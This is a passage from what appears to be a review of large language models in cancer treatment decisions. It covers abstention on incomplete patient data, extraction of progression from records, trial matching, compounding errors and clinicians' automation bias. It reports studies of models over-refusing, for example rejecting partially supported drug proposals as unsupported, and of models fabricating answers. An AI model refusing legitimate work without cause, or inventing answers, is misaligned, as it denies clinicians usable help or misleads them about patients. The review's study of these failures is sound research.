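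Osimertinib for the lung cancer patient would be rated "supported" if the letter said the patient was fit and untreated, and "insufficient information" if the letter left out the treatment history.

Ashrafi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, with four kinds of prompt, and compared them with a checker they built from fixed rules. The results for GPT-4o were:

| System | Recognized missing facts (60 cases) | Recognized the need for review (60 cases) | Accuracy on all 500 cases |
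|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 12% | 2% | 68% |
| With passages from CIViC | 5% | 0% | 61% |
| With passages and steps for verifying evidence | 37% | 2% | 55% |
| With a six-step checklist | 58% | 0% | 74% |
| Rule-based checker, no LLM | 87% | 93% | 91% |

The models misclassified between 83% and 100% of the "partially supported" cases, depending on the model and prompt. Ashrafi and colleagues call this over-refusal, but the term fits only some of the errors. With the checklist, GPT-4o rejected 29 of the 60 proposals as "unsupported" but approved the other 31 as "supported", without the warning they needed, even though the patient might be too frail for the drug.

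The problem did not show in the overall safety score, which was 90.1 out of 100 for the checklist version and 92.4 for the rule-based checker. Both scored high because the score depends mostly on whether a system withholds the label "supported" from doubtful proposals, and little on whether it then picks the right one of the other three labels.

The rule-based checker has an unfair advantage because the same team produced its rules and the reference labels from the same definitions. When Ashrafi and colleagues removed five molecular profiles from its knowledge base, its accuracy on the 165 affected cases fell to 47.9%, mostly because it returned "insufficient information" for drugs it had previously approved. That is a safe way to fail, but patients with rare alterations would get this result most often.

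Two oncologists who treat lung cancer also labeled 50 of the cases. One matched the reference in every case and the other in 34. The second oncologist agreed with the reference on 19 of the 20 "unsupported" proposals, but on only 1 of the 10 cases with "insufficient information". In seven of the disagreements, the first oncologist required the performance status and earlier treatment, while the second accepted the molecular evidence as enough. Some of this may reflect how strictly each applied the written definitions. Still, if experienced oncologists can't agree on when a case has too little information, a model's score for recognizing such cases partly depends on whose standard the test uses.

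### Prompts, checklists and referral

The easiest fix is to tell the model not to answer when it is unsure. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the right answer from medical exam questions and allowed five models to abstain. The models still picked one of the remaining wrong answers about 70% of the time. A prompt that encouraged abstention reduced this to 48%. On questions that did have a right answer, four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy, while Grok 3 became much more cautious and lost more.

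Prompting helps, but much of the problem remains. Watanabe and colleagues found that prompts mostly changed how often models abstained and did little to help them tell which cases required it. With a cautious prompt, for example, Llama 4 Maverick recognized 86% of the undecidable cases, up from 64%, but its accuracy on the decidable ones fell from 81% to 62%. The researchers conclude that reducing premature answers inevitably increases needless abstentions. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception in their results, improving from 43% to 67% on the undecidable cases while staying at 100% on the decidable ones.

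Whether a question lists abstaining as an option also seems to matter. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 abstained correctly on 82 of 100 exam questions that had no right answer and on 80 of 100 that lacked the necessary context. In the test by Handler and colleagues, its predecessor, Opus 4.7, picked a wrong answer on 81% of the altered questions from the same exam set. The newer model may be better, but the later test also offered "None of the other answers is correct" or "not enough information" as a choice, which is easier than declining unprompted. A hospital could do the same by adding the option "cannot recommend until someone supplies the following fact" to the form that the model fills in.

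Giving a model more of the patient's record does not reliably stop it from answering when information is missing. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) contains 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record never states, which a model should decline to answer. Four models answered between 1% and 12% of them when they saw only the latest visit, and between 9% and 30% when they saw the full history. A longer record probably gives a model more material for a plausible answer.

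A forced checklist of required fields looks more promising, provided that ordinary software enforces it. In OpenMTB-Audit, putting the checklist in the prompt raised GPT-4o's recognition of missing facts from 12% to 58%, but it did almost nothing for GPT-4o-mini (7% to 12%). The rule-based checker, which looks for stage, performance status, earlier treatment and a validated biomarker, reached 87% and does not depend on the model noticing the gap. It can't detect wrong entries in the patient's record, and it will sometimes stop a case that an oncologist would be willing to decide.

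The rule from ClinDet-Bench could reduce those needless stops. When a field is empty, software could run the model once for each plausible value, such as "no earlier EGFR inhibitor" and "progressed on osimertinib", and prompt the user for that specific fact only if the recommendation changes. This would work only as well as the model uses the facts it receives, so a hospital would need to test it.

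Zhang and colleagues recommend referring cases beyond a model's competence to a person, but it is difficult to decide which cases those are. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models choose between making a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and handing the case to a clinician. Each model saw the same 200 situations, built from 50 synthetic patients, and in 137 of them the models did not all make the same choice. Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more information in half of the cases where it had already seen everything. Separating asking from deferring avoided some of Qwen's wrong diagnoses, but it also removed some right ones. If a hospital relied on a model to judge its own limits, the patients referred to a clinician would therefore depend on which model the hospital bought.

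Developers can also train a model to ask. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, used records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. Their small model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, starts with a one-line summary, requests facts from the record and then recommends a first treatment. Another model grades the information gathering, the treatment and the reasoning from 0 to 5 each, and the reward is

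reward = (information + treatment + reasoning) / 15 − 0.2 × (invalid request) − 0.4 × (no recommendation)

where each bracket after a minus sign is 1 if the problem occurred and 0 if not. After training, the small model scored 18.8% higher than GPT-5.2, and it made fewer requests as training went on. This shows that asking useful questions is a trainable skill, though GPT-5.2 had no training on this particular reward.

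However, the setup does not teach a model to stop. A model that runs out of turns without making a recommendation loses 0.4, even if a careful doctor would also have declined to make one. When the record lacks a requested fact, the software returns the closest available field instead of reporting the gap. A query about earlier EGFR inhibitors could return some other entry about treatment, with no indication that the answer was missing.

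A convincing test would give each model three versions of the same patient's case: one with the earlier treatment, one without it, and one missing only a fact that several oncologists agree does not affect the choice of drug. The correct response would be a drug recommendation for the first and third versions and a question about earlier treatment for the second, so a model that always recommended a drug, or never did, would score poorly. The cases should come from real records. Oncologists should answer them through the same interface, and their disagreements should be reported next to the models' errors. Current models should be tested with and without a software check for required fields, because the older results suggest the check may matter more than the choice of model.

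## Patient data and computable phenotyping

A software check for required fields can catch an empty field for earlier treatment, but it cannot help if the treatment is recorded in a form that software misreads, or if two doctors would fill in the field differently. The importance of the debate over the source of treatment knowledge therefore depends partly on how often systems get the patient's data wrong.

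### One alteration, several treatments

For the lung cancer patient with EGFR L858R, the usual treatment changes with these facts:

| Fact about the patient | Usual consequence |
|---|---|
| The tumor is small and has not spread | Surgery comes first, and osimertinib may follow it |
| The cancer has spread, and the patient has taken no drugs for it | An EGFR inhibitor, usually osimertinib, is part of the first treatment |
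| The cancer progressed on erlotinib, an older EGFR inhibitor | Doctors test for a second alteration, T790M, which osimertinib can overcome |
| The cancer progressed on osimertinib | Chemotherapy, often with another drug, or a clinical trial |
| The patient is too ill for chemotherapy | A tablet such as osimertinib may still be possible |
| The patient's lungs are already inflamed | Osimertinib can cause dangerous lung inflammation, so doctors consider other drugs |

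Treatment also depends on the type of cancer. A BRAF inhibitor alone can shrink a melanoma with BRAF V600E, but oncologists combine it with an antibody against EGFR to treat colorectal cancer with the same alteration.

Health records often lack these facts or hold them only as free text. *VISTA Architect* (Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assembles patients' histories for Stanford's chest cancer tumor board. Among its 1,180 patients, performance status was unknown for 29%, and a third had no molecular results on record. *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* (Balaji, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emory University's cancer registry had no usable entry on metastasis for 675 of 1,260 patients (54%). Registries also mostly describe the cancer at diagnosis, so they miss metastases that appear later.

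Tannier and Kalra (2025), in *Clinical Research Informatics*, point out that precise diagnosis codes are often missing from records, so researchers have to infer the details from other data. A computable phenotype specifies how to make that inference consistently.

### Building a computable phenotype

If a hospital wants software to find every patient with "metastatic lung cancer, progressed on a first EGFR inhibitor", someone must define each term precisely, even though an oncologist would understand the phrase at once.

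"Lung cancer" should exclude small cell lung cancer, which doctors treat with different drugs. "First" could mean the first EGFR inhibitor the patient ever took, or a first-generation one such as erlotinib. "Metastatic" needs a rule for spots on a scan that the radiologist calls suspicious. Balaji and colleagues told their reviewers to count unconfirmed suspicions as negative, and Kiiskinen and colleagues traced some of their system's errors to similar wording.

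"Progressed" is the hardest word to define. Clinical trials measure tumors on scans under fixed criteria called RECIST. Flatiron Health, an American company that sells research data drawn from cancer patients' records, found that it could not apply these criteria strictly to routine records, so it relies on the clinician's written assessment. Lambert, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records*, a study from Manitoba, Canada, defined progression as tumor growth that requires a change of treatment. A patient whose doctor writes "slight progression, continue osimertinib" has progressed by Flatiron's definition but not by Lambert's. Lambert's definition seems better for deciding who needs a new drug now, and Flatiron's for studying how long a drug works.

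Next the team chooses the data elements. The standard diagnosis code for lung cancer covers both small cell and non-small cell disease, so the type has to come from the pathology report. The drugs come from prescriptions, where osimertinib may appear under its brand name, Tagrisso. Progression is usually recorded only in the doctors' notes. This step can take a lot of work. *SHREC* (Pungitore, Yadav et al., 2025) cites a long COVID phenotype for which experts had to review 6,569 terms by hand to cover 151 symptoms.

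The team can then write the logic. Let M be the date when the cancer became metastatic, A the date when the patient started an EGFR inhibitor for the first time, Z the date when the patient stopped it (or today, if still taking it), and P the date of progression. A patient with non-small cell lung cancer fits the phenotype if

M ≤ A and A < P ≤ Z + 30 days

The 30-day window includes patients whose doctor stops the drug shortly before the scan that confirms progression. For example, a patient fits the definition if they had metastases in March 2025, started osimertinib in April 2025 and progressed in February 2026 while still taking it.

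Another patient had surgery in 2023. On January 20, 2026, her doctor found metastases and wrote "progression", and she started osimertinib on February 2. If the software dates the progression two weeks late, to February 3, it falls one day after she started the drug. She then fits the phenotype, and a system that uses it would advise against osimertinib, even though she has not progressed on it.

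Errors of this size are common. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, tested five models on the records of 5,939 patients in North Carolina. The best ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment about 55% of the time, and a date within 30 days about 85% of the time. Progression dates are probably harder to get right than these. Requiring at least two months between A and P would protect the second patient, but it would miss people whose cancer grows very quickly on the drug.

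People then read a sample of charts and compare their answers with the software's. Lambert and colleagues had two trained reviewers label each doctor's note, with a third to settle disagreements. They used separate labels for real progression and for notes that only mention it, such as "the patient's symptoms are progressing well". Among the breast cancer notes in their final test, 582 recorded progression and 817 only mentioned it. They also had to delete the heading "PROGRESS NOTE" so it would not confuse the models.

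Finally, the phenotype has to work at other hospitals. These may use different drug codes or abbreviations, or store their reports in a form that software reads badly. Lambert and colleagues left out radiology and pathology reports because extracting text from the PDF files ran the columns together. *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text*, a systematic review of software that fills clinical registries, found that 73% of the studies had no test on outside data.

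### Rules and language models compared

The oldest way to detect progression is to write rules for billing data, such as "a new cancer drug means progression". Lambert and colleagues report that when such rules caught more than 90% of the true cases, about half or fewer of the cases they flagged were real. One reason for the false positives is that patients also change drugs because of side effects. Someone who switched from erlotinib because of a rash would be recorded as resistant to it, and might not be offered a related drug that could work.

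Lambert and colleagues trained three older language models, all much smaller than today's LLMs, to read the notes instead. On breast cancer notes, the two that could read longer texts found 87% to 94% of the notes that recorded progression, and 78% to 92% of the notes they flagged did record it. On colorectal cancer notes, they found only 73% to 79%. All the models could spare reviewers from reading more than 84% of the notes. But when the two better models fully replaced chart review for breast cancer, three of the four versions overestimated how many patients had progressed.

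The most direct comparison concerns a different fact, whether a patient has interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. Several cancer drugs can cause it, and it can be fatal. *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models* (Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 open LLMs with 20 published sets of rules on 309 cancer patients whose records contained a code for the disease. Two lung specialists decided which patients had it. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported percentages.

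| Method | Data used | Patients flagged | Truly had the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most precise set of rules | Billing data | 15 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Billing data | 49 | 44 |
| Best rules that need no specialist's code | Billing data | 158 | 102 |
| Qwen3-32B | Doctors' notes | 152 | 120 |
| Qwen3-14B | Both | 75 | 75 |

The second row is the most impressive, because a small model with no special training found more than three times as many true cases as the rules did from the same data, with similar precision. The table somewhat overstates the LLMs' performance, since its LLM results are the best of 36 combinations of model and data. Every patient already had a code for the disease, so the study does not show how well the models would do on ordinary records.

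Errors like these also distort what researchers learn about treatments when they use phenotypes to study past patients. Larghero and colleagues simulated a drug that triples the odds of lung disease. If a study identified cases with the rules in the third row, the odds would appear to rise by only 7%, and the study would need about 27,200 patients to detect the effect reliably. If it identified cases from billing data and notes together, it would need 591.

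LLMs do less well when the order of events matters. Pungitore and colleagues asked small open models which kinds of breathing support intensive care patients had received. The best model averaged 0.85 when the answer was one treatment or none, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For sequences, such as a mask followed by a ventilator, it averaged 0.60. Oncology phenotypes such as "progressed on a first EGFR inhibitor" also depend on the order of events. The models tested were lightweight ones from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones would probably do better.

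Inconsistent or incomplete records are another weak point. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* describes a test on 40 invented letters about lung cancer patients, each with one typing error, one ambiguity or contradiction, and one missing fact. The typing errors did not affect accuracy, but the contradictions and especially the missing facts reduced it substantially.

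How the software presents the record to the model also greatly affects accuracy. Kiiskinen and colleagues' system first merges repeated mentions of an event in a patient's record into a single entry, dated to when the event happened instead of when someone wrote it down. It then fills in 15 facts for the tumor board. On 30 patients, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 67% when the same models used passages that a plain search fetched from the raw record. For earlier surgery, the figures were 97% and 37%, probably because a search finds many mentions of surgery without establishing which operation came first or whether it took place.

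Across all 1,180 patients, the system was right 96.4% of the time. GPT-5 did part of the extraction and also graded the results, so its grades needed an independent check. Clinicians checked the grades for the 30 patients, disagreed with none and were unsure about 4.6%. However, the 15 facts do not include progression or earlier drugs, which the phenotype depends on most.

Some teams combine language models with ordinary code. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), the open model Llama 3.3 70B reads short segments of a document and quotes the words that support each item it extracts. Ordinary code then calculates how long each patient went without progression. This lets a reviewer see whether a mistake came from the reading or from the arithmetic. However, the code ends the progression-free period at the next recorded progression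 or the start of the next treatment, whichever comes first, so a patient who switches treatment because of a rash is still counted as having progressed.

### Can a model write the code?

An LLM can also write the phenotype's logic once, and ordinary software can then apply it to every patient. Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, gave OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 five published phenotypes, including type 2 diabetes and acute kidney injury. For each phenotype, each model wrote one database query from the full document, one from only its text and tables, and one from only its diagrams. Two experts rated the 30 queries from 0 to 4 on seven qualities, such as correct logic and timing.

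The queries from text were nearly as good as those from the full documents, but the queries from diagrams were far worse. Both models did best on autoimmune disease, whose document spells out its logic almost like a program. Yan and colleagues conclude that the documentation limits the results more than the models' ability does.

The documentation matters, but the models also made serious mistakes when they had complete documents. For autoimmune disease, o3 accepted a single diagnosis where the definition required repeated ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 added conditions that were not on the list. When Opus had only the text and tables of the kidney phenotype, it wrote "at least 3 times" where the definition required "more than 3 times". The study compared two models of similar strength, so it cannot show how much a better one would help. It also did not check which patients the queries would select,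 and none of the five phenotypes concerned cancer.

Given this finding, a hospital that wants code for the EGFR phenotype should give the model the definitions of M, A, Z and P and the rule that links them, rather than a flowchart or the phrase "progressed on a first EGFR inhibitor". An expert must then check the query, which is much easier when the rule is explicit. Most existing phenotypes are simpler than the EGFR one. Tannier and Kalra describe a study of 33 definitions, few of which combined several conditions.

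### Progression in 14 cancer types

In the largest test of LLMs on cancer progression, Flatiron Health (2025) reports that a Claude model extracted progression from the records of patients with 14 types of cancer about as accurately as trained human reviewers, measured by F1. The model and the reviewers also gave nearly identical estimates of progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

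Flatiron judged the model with its own framework, VALID, which Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025) set out in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*. Its three pillars would apply to the EGFR phenotype as follows:

- Benchmarking against people: one expert and the model each extract the progression date, and the researchers score both against a second expert's answers.
- Automated checks: software looks for impossible or contradictory values, such as progression after death or a drug that ends before it starts.
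- Replication: the researchers repeat a known analysis, such as how long patients stay on osimertinib before progression, and see whether the result matches human-extracted data or an outside source.

The first pillar improves on the usual method of treating one expert's answers as the truth. If a second expert agrees with the first only 85% of the time, a model that also scores 85% is doing as well as can be expected.

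The third pillar suits research better than care. Suppose a model misses disease progression in ten patients and wrongly records it in ten others. The survival curve may barely change, even though twenty patients' records are wrong. Nearly identical curves are reassuring for a company that supplies research data, but a tumor board needs each patient's record to be right.

The model did less well in endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer. Aaron Cohen, who led the study, said in *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* (Borfitz, 2025) that it had trouble distinguishing the first tests for advanced disease from early progression, as in the case of the woman who started osimertinib in February. Human reviewers tend to struggle with the same cases. Cohen also said that a model needs the right amount of text, because too little leaves out the answer and too much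 leads to fabricated answers.

Flatiron has a commercial interest in these results. It is an affiliate of the drug company Roche, and its *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research* promotes studies that use the company's own prostate cancer dataset. Flatiron's announcement gives no scores for individual cancers, but the company did disclose the weak results in three of them. The framework has since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, so others can apply it to Flatiron's data and their own.

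Estevez and colleagues also recommend scoring models separately for different groups of patients. When Flatiron did this for breast cancer diagnoses and dates, the model missed more cases among patients aged 75 and over. One possible cause, Cohen suggested, is that some older patients spend the winter in Florida and see another oncologist there, whose notes never reach the record at home. A model reading the home record can't extract a progression documented only in those notes.

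### From the sequencer to the database

Data about a tumor's genes go through several steps before a knowledge base can use them. The laboratory must first decide whether an alteration is real. A sequencer reads many short pieces of DNA, and software counts the pieces that cover each position (the depth) and calculates what share of them differ from the reference genome. Laboratories often apply fixed cutoffs to these numbers, but a real alteration that only some of the tumor's cells carry, as can happen with T790M, may fall below the cutoffs, and sequencing errors may exceed them. Specialists therefore inspect borderline cases by eye.

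*AVA* (Chin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to judge whether apparent DNA alterations are real. Each agent examines the individual pieces of DNA, writes small programs to test its suspicions, and gives a verdict with reasons. In one case, all four pieces showing a change came from the same DNA strand, which can be a sign of error. The agent checked whether the pieces belonged at that position, found no other mismatches nearby, and correctly accepted the alteration.

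On 300 borderline cases, half of them real alterations, the agents were right 90% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, while the best possible cutoff was right 81% of the time. The open model GLM 5.3 Flash missed about 2 of the 150 real alterations and accepted about 20 false ones. The cutoff missed 38 and accepted 17. A standard statistical filter did as well as the agents, but it had been used to help produce the answer key.

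Results on 56 alterations from real patients were weaker. The agents, running on a smaller open model, were right 82% of the time, well above the cutoff's 62.5%. But they missed about 8 of the 28 true alterations, while the cutoff missed 5. The cutoff also made no errors on easy cases, where the agents made some, so Chin and colleagues suggest keeping the cutoff for those.

The next step is to extract the alteration from the report into structured fields. In 2026, Chandwani, Keswarpu and colleagues tested models from their employer, ConcertAI, on 1,652 biomarker records of lung and breast cancer patients (*Comparing LLM-Based to Expert-Curated Extraction for Biomarker Attributes*). The F1 score was 0.97 for the biomarker's name and 0.75 for the variant type, meaning the specific change, such as G12C or T790M. A system that extracts the gene but not the specific change would treat T315I as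 an ordinary ABL1 alteration.

F1 for variant type varied widely around the average. It was at least 0.88 for EGFR and KRAS, but 0.53 for ALK and 0.57 for ROS1. The specific change matters in ALK too, since G1202R makes lung cancers resistant to several ALK inhibitors but usually not to lorlatinib. For KRAS, F1 was only 0.57 for whether the result was positive or negative, so a system could read "G12C" correctly and still get wrong whether the patient has it.

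All the records came from 31 patients, so these figures are rough. At Stanford, only 4% of patients had an ALK alteration and 1.6% had a ROS1 alteration. Unless ConcertAI picked patients for these genes, the low scores may come from the notes of one or two people.

The names of cancers and drugs in the record then have to match the standard terms in the knowledge base. Entries such as "lung adeno" or "AZD9291" (an early name for osimertinib) match nothing until someone translates them. In *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports*, commercial LLM software chose the right term from OncoTree, a standard list of cancer types, for 84% of 150 reports at first and 92% after the team revised its instructions. The team used those same reports to improve the instructions, so accuracy on new ones may be lower. LLMs without such help can do much worse. Pungitore and colleagues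 cite a study in which GPT-4, by now an old model, got only about half of the codes right when reproducing existing phenotypes.

### Matching patients to trials

For a patient whose cancer has progressed on osimertinib, the best option may be a clinical trial, and trials have long lists of entry criteria. Matching a patient to a trial depends mostly on the patient's data, because the trial documents state the criteria.

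TrialGPT, which the US National Institutes of Health introduced in 2024, was an early LLM system for matching patients to clinical trials. *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* describes its task as searching many trials for one patient, the reverse of what a trial's organizers do. TrialGPT retrieves candidate trials, judges the patient against each criterion, and ranks the trials. According to *From matching to facilitation* (2026), it judged 87.3% of individual criteria correctly and cut screening time by more than 40%.

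Later teams took the system into hospitals. *Translating evidence into practice* (2026) reports on a version that runs locally at UT Health San Antonio. It found 9 of 11 eligible patients (81.8%), while manual screening found 4 (36.4%). With so few patients, the advantage is probably real but its size is very uncertain. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* summarizes a prospective study of a different system in 3,804 patients. Oncologists confirmed about 75% of the matches it proposed, and the median screening time, including the clinicians' review, fell from about 120 minutes to 30.

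The wording of the criteria also affects accuracy. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026), three models screened 85 patients and found between 83% and 92% of the matches that human reviewers had found. The models disagreed with the reviewers more often on longer criteria. The smallest model, Mistral-7B, found the most matches.

A patient may be eligible for a trial that is not a good choice for them. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) criticizes earlier systems for assessing only eligibility when clinicians need a recommendation. It introduces TrialGPT 2.0 and tests it on 1,340 patient-trial pairs from research centers, community clinics and a patient advocacy group, then prospectively in a precision oncology tumor board's trial review.

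*From matching to facilitation* argues that matching is no longer the main obstacle, because fewer than 5% of adult cancer patients join a trial and that share has barely changed in two decades. The steady share suggests that something besides matching keeps patients out of trials. But at 87.3% accuracy per criterion, matching still makes more errors than the argument allows for.

### How errors multiply along the chain

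A recommendation is right only if every fact it depends on is right. If the first fact is correct with probability p₁, the second with p₂ and so on, and the errors are independent, then

P(all correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a treatment choice depends on five fields, each 95% correct. All five are correct for 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of patients. If the system then looks up the treatment with 93% accuracy, as Jun's almanac system did on clinicians' questions, the fields and the treatment are all correct for 0.77 × 0.93 ≈ 72% of patients.

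Kiiskinen and colleagues' measured accuracies allow the same calculation. Their system was right for 95.3% of diagnoses, 95.0% of metastasis entries, 95.4% of genetic results, 95.5% of current drugs and 98.1% of performance statuses. Multiplying these gives 81%, or 75% with the lookup step included. If a trial has 20 criteria and the model judges each with 87.3% accuracy, all 20 judgments are right only about 7% of the time, although many of the errors will not change whether the patient qualifies.

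Changing one number at a time shows how much of the problem is treatment knowledge:

| Each of five fields correct | Treatment knowledge correct | Whole chain correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 72% |
| 95% | 100% | 77% |
| 99% | 93% | 88% |
| 95% | 60% | 46% |

For a common alteration with an approved drug, perfect treatment knowledge would add only 5 points, while better patient data would add 16. The last row is closer to the case of a rare alteration with little evidence. Models and databases are much less reliable in that case, and most of the error comes from treatment knowledge.

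These figures assume that errors are independent, and they may not be. Suppose five fields are recorded for 100 patients, and each field is wrong for 5 of them. If the same 5 patients have all the errors, 95 records are fully correct. If no patient has more than one error, 75 are fully correct. Independent errors would leave about 77 fully correct, which is close to the worst case.

In practice, errors probably cluster in the same patients. A patient who sees another oncologist for the winter is likely to have several wrong fields, and one misread date can make the entries for metastasis, current drug and progression all wrong. Clustering would raise the average above 72%, but a few patients, perhaps the oldest or those with the longest histories, would have records with several errors.

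An error in a patient's data does not always lead to the wrong treatment. If the system misses a lymph node metastasis in a patient whose cancer has also spread to the liver, the choice of drug stays the same. But if it misses progression on osimertinib, it will recommend osimertinib again, even with a perfect knowledge base.

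## Can clinicians catch the errors?

When a system recommends osimertinib to a patient whose cancer has already progressed on it, the last safeguard is the oncologist who reads the recommendation. All three positions rely on this kind of human review. Advocates of model-supplied knowledge build it into their systems, CIViC requires contributors to check every AI draft against the paper, and the framework of Mathes and colleagues calls for a human to validate every output.

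To catch an error, a reviewer needs the right source, enough time and enough knowledge. The osimertinib recommendation may link to a guideline that fully supports it, because the mistake concerns the patient's history, not the guideline. The reviewer then also needs the chart and time to find last spring's note about progression. A hematologist who knows the T315I alteration will immediately reject imatinib for the leukemia patient, but a general oncologist who has never seen it would have to read the evidence and may see no reason to.

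### How many errors get through

The earlier formula for harm per patient, without the cost of an error, gives the share of patients whom an error reaches:

errors reaching patients = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of those errors that reviewers miss

If 7% of a system's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, then 1.4% of all recommendations are wrong and go uncaught (0.07 × 0.20). If errors in the patient's data raise the share of wrong recommendations to 28%, as in the five-field chain, the uncaught share rises to 5.6%.

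The missed share in the formula depends on which patients the model gets wrong as well as on the reviewer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Suppose a model is wrong for 7 patients in 100, and a doctor working alone would be wrong for 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the doctor would be right in five or six of the model's seven errors. If five of those seven patients have rare alterations that the doctor doesn't know either, she can catch only two of the errors.

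### What the oncology studies measured

No published experiment seems to have given oncologists wrong advice about a targeted drug and counted how many noticed. The oncology studies instead measure how well doctors do on average with a model's help, combining cases where its advice was good with cases where it was bad.

In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested doctors on 60 liver cancer cases, with and without a model the researchers had trained for this disease. The choices were mostly between surgery, ablation, transplantation and similar treatments, so the study provides little evidence about tumor genetics.

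| | Right first choice, alone | Right first choice, with the model | Time per decision, alone | Time per decision, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 63.3% | 73.0% | 26.3 s | 23.5 s |
| Attending physicians | 66.7% | 63.2% | 59.2 s | 27.4 s |

The model's first choice was right 79.2% of the time. The attending physicians would have done better by accepting it every time, but with its help they were no more accurate than before and took half as long. In at least 16% of all decisions, they must have chosen wrongly when the model's choice was right. When a correct second choice also counted, their accuracy rose with the model's help from 80.0% to 88.3%. But 27 seconds is too short to read a patient's history and check a guideline, so these doctors were reacting to the advice rather than reviewing it.

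*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, with 250 physicians from 98 institutions. Each physician wrote treatment plans for nine difficult cases: three alone, three with passages from a search of a knowledge base, and three with an AI agent that uses the same knowledge base. An expert panel had listed what a good plan for each case must contain, and AI judges scored the plans against this list from 0 to 100. The average scores were 53.4 alone, 61.1 with the search and 66.3 with the agent.

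The agent's own plans, written in the same format, scored 19 points higher than the plans of the physicians it assisted, so the physicians left out much of what the agent offered. At least one AI judge found a conflict, a wrongly connected condition or an omission in 12 of the agent's 40 full reports. Wang and colleagues did not record which suggestions the physicians read, adopted or rejected, so the study cannot show whether the physicians noticed any of these problems.

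### Doctors who received wrong advice

The best evidence on missed errors comes from other specialties. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer of a retrieval system with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts also allow a breakdown of all 736 decisions:

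| System's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 61 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 44 |

The system was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians also ended up wrong in 61 (66%) of them. At that rate, the 7% error rate in the earlier example would fall only to 4.6%. Most of the missed errors were on questions that the physicians had also got wrong on their own, which is the overlap that *Complementary Vulnerabilities* warns about.

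The physicians also finished with a wrong answer in 67 decisions where the system was right. The simple formula leaves this out, so it needs a second term:

final errors = e × m + (1 − e) × r

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *m* the share of its errors that reviewers miss, and *r* the share of its right answers that reviewers fail to accept. For this study, the combined error rate is 0.125 × 0.66 + 0.875 × 0.104 ≈ 17.4%. The system alone was wrong 12.5% of the time and the physicians alone 29.2%, so the combination did better than the physicians alone but worse than the system alone. In the example where the system errs 7% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, wrongly rejecting 5% of the good recommendations would raise the total error rate from 1.4% to about 6%.

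Citations that seem to support a wrong answer may make clinicians less likely to reject it. In the 48 decisions where a physician was right and the system wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no cited passage seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. A real article about imatinib in ABL1 leukemia could mislead the reviewer of a T315I case in the same way. But the numbers are small, and physicians who already found the system's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support in its citations. Chanda and colleagues also told participants not to consult other sources, so a reviewer with access to CIViC and a few more minutes might catch more errors.

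*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on the use and limits of AI. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group saw the original suggestions, while the other saw suggestions into which the researchers had put serious errors in three of the six cases. The group shown the errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other group. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower on average. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be because the original suggestions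 helped the first group, rather than because the errors harmed the second.

### What makes errors easier to miss

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output gets harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. Both findings apply when a generalist asks about a rare alteration, because the answer is hard to check.

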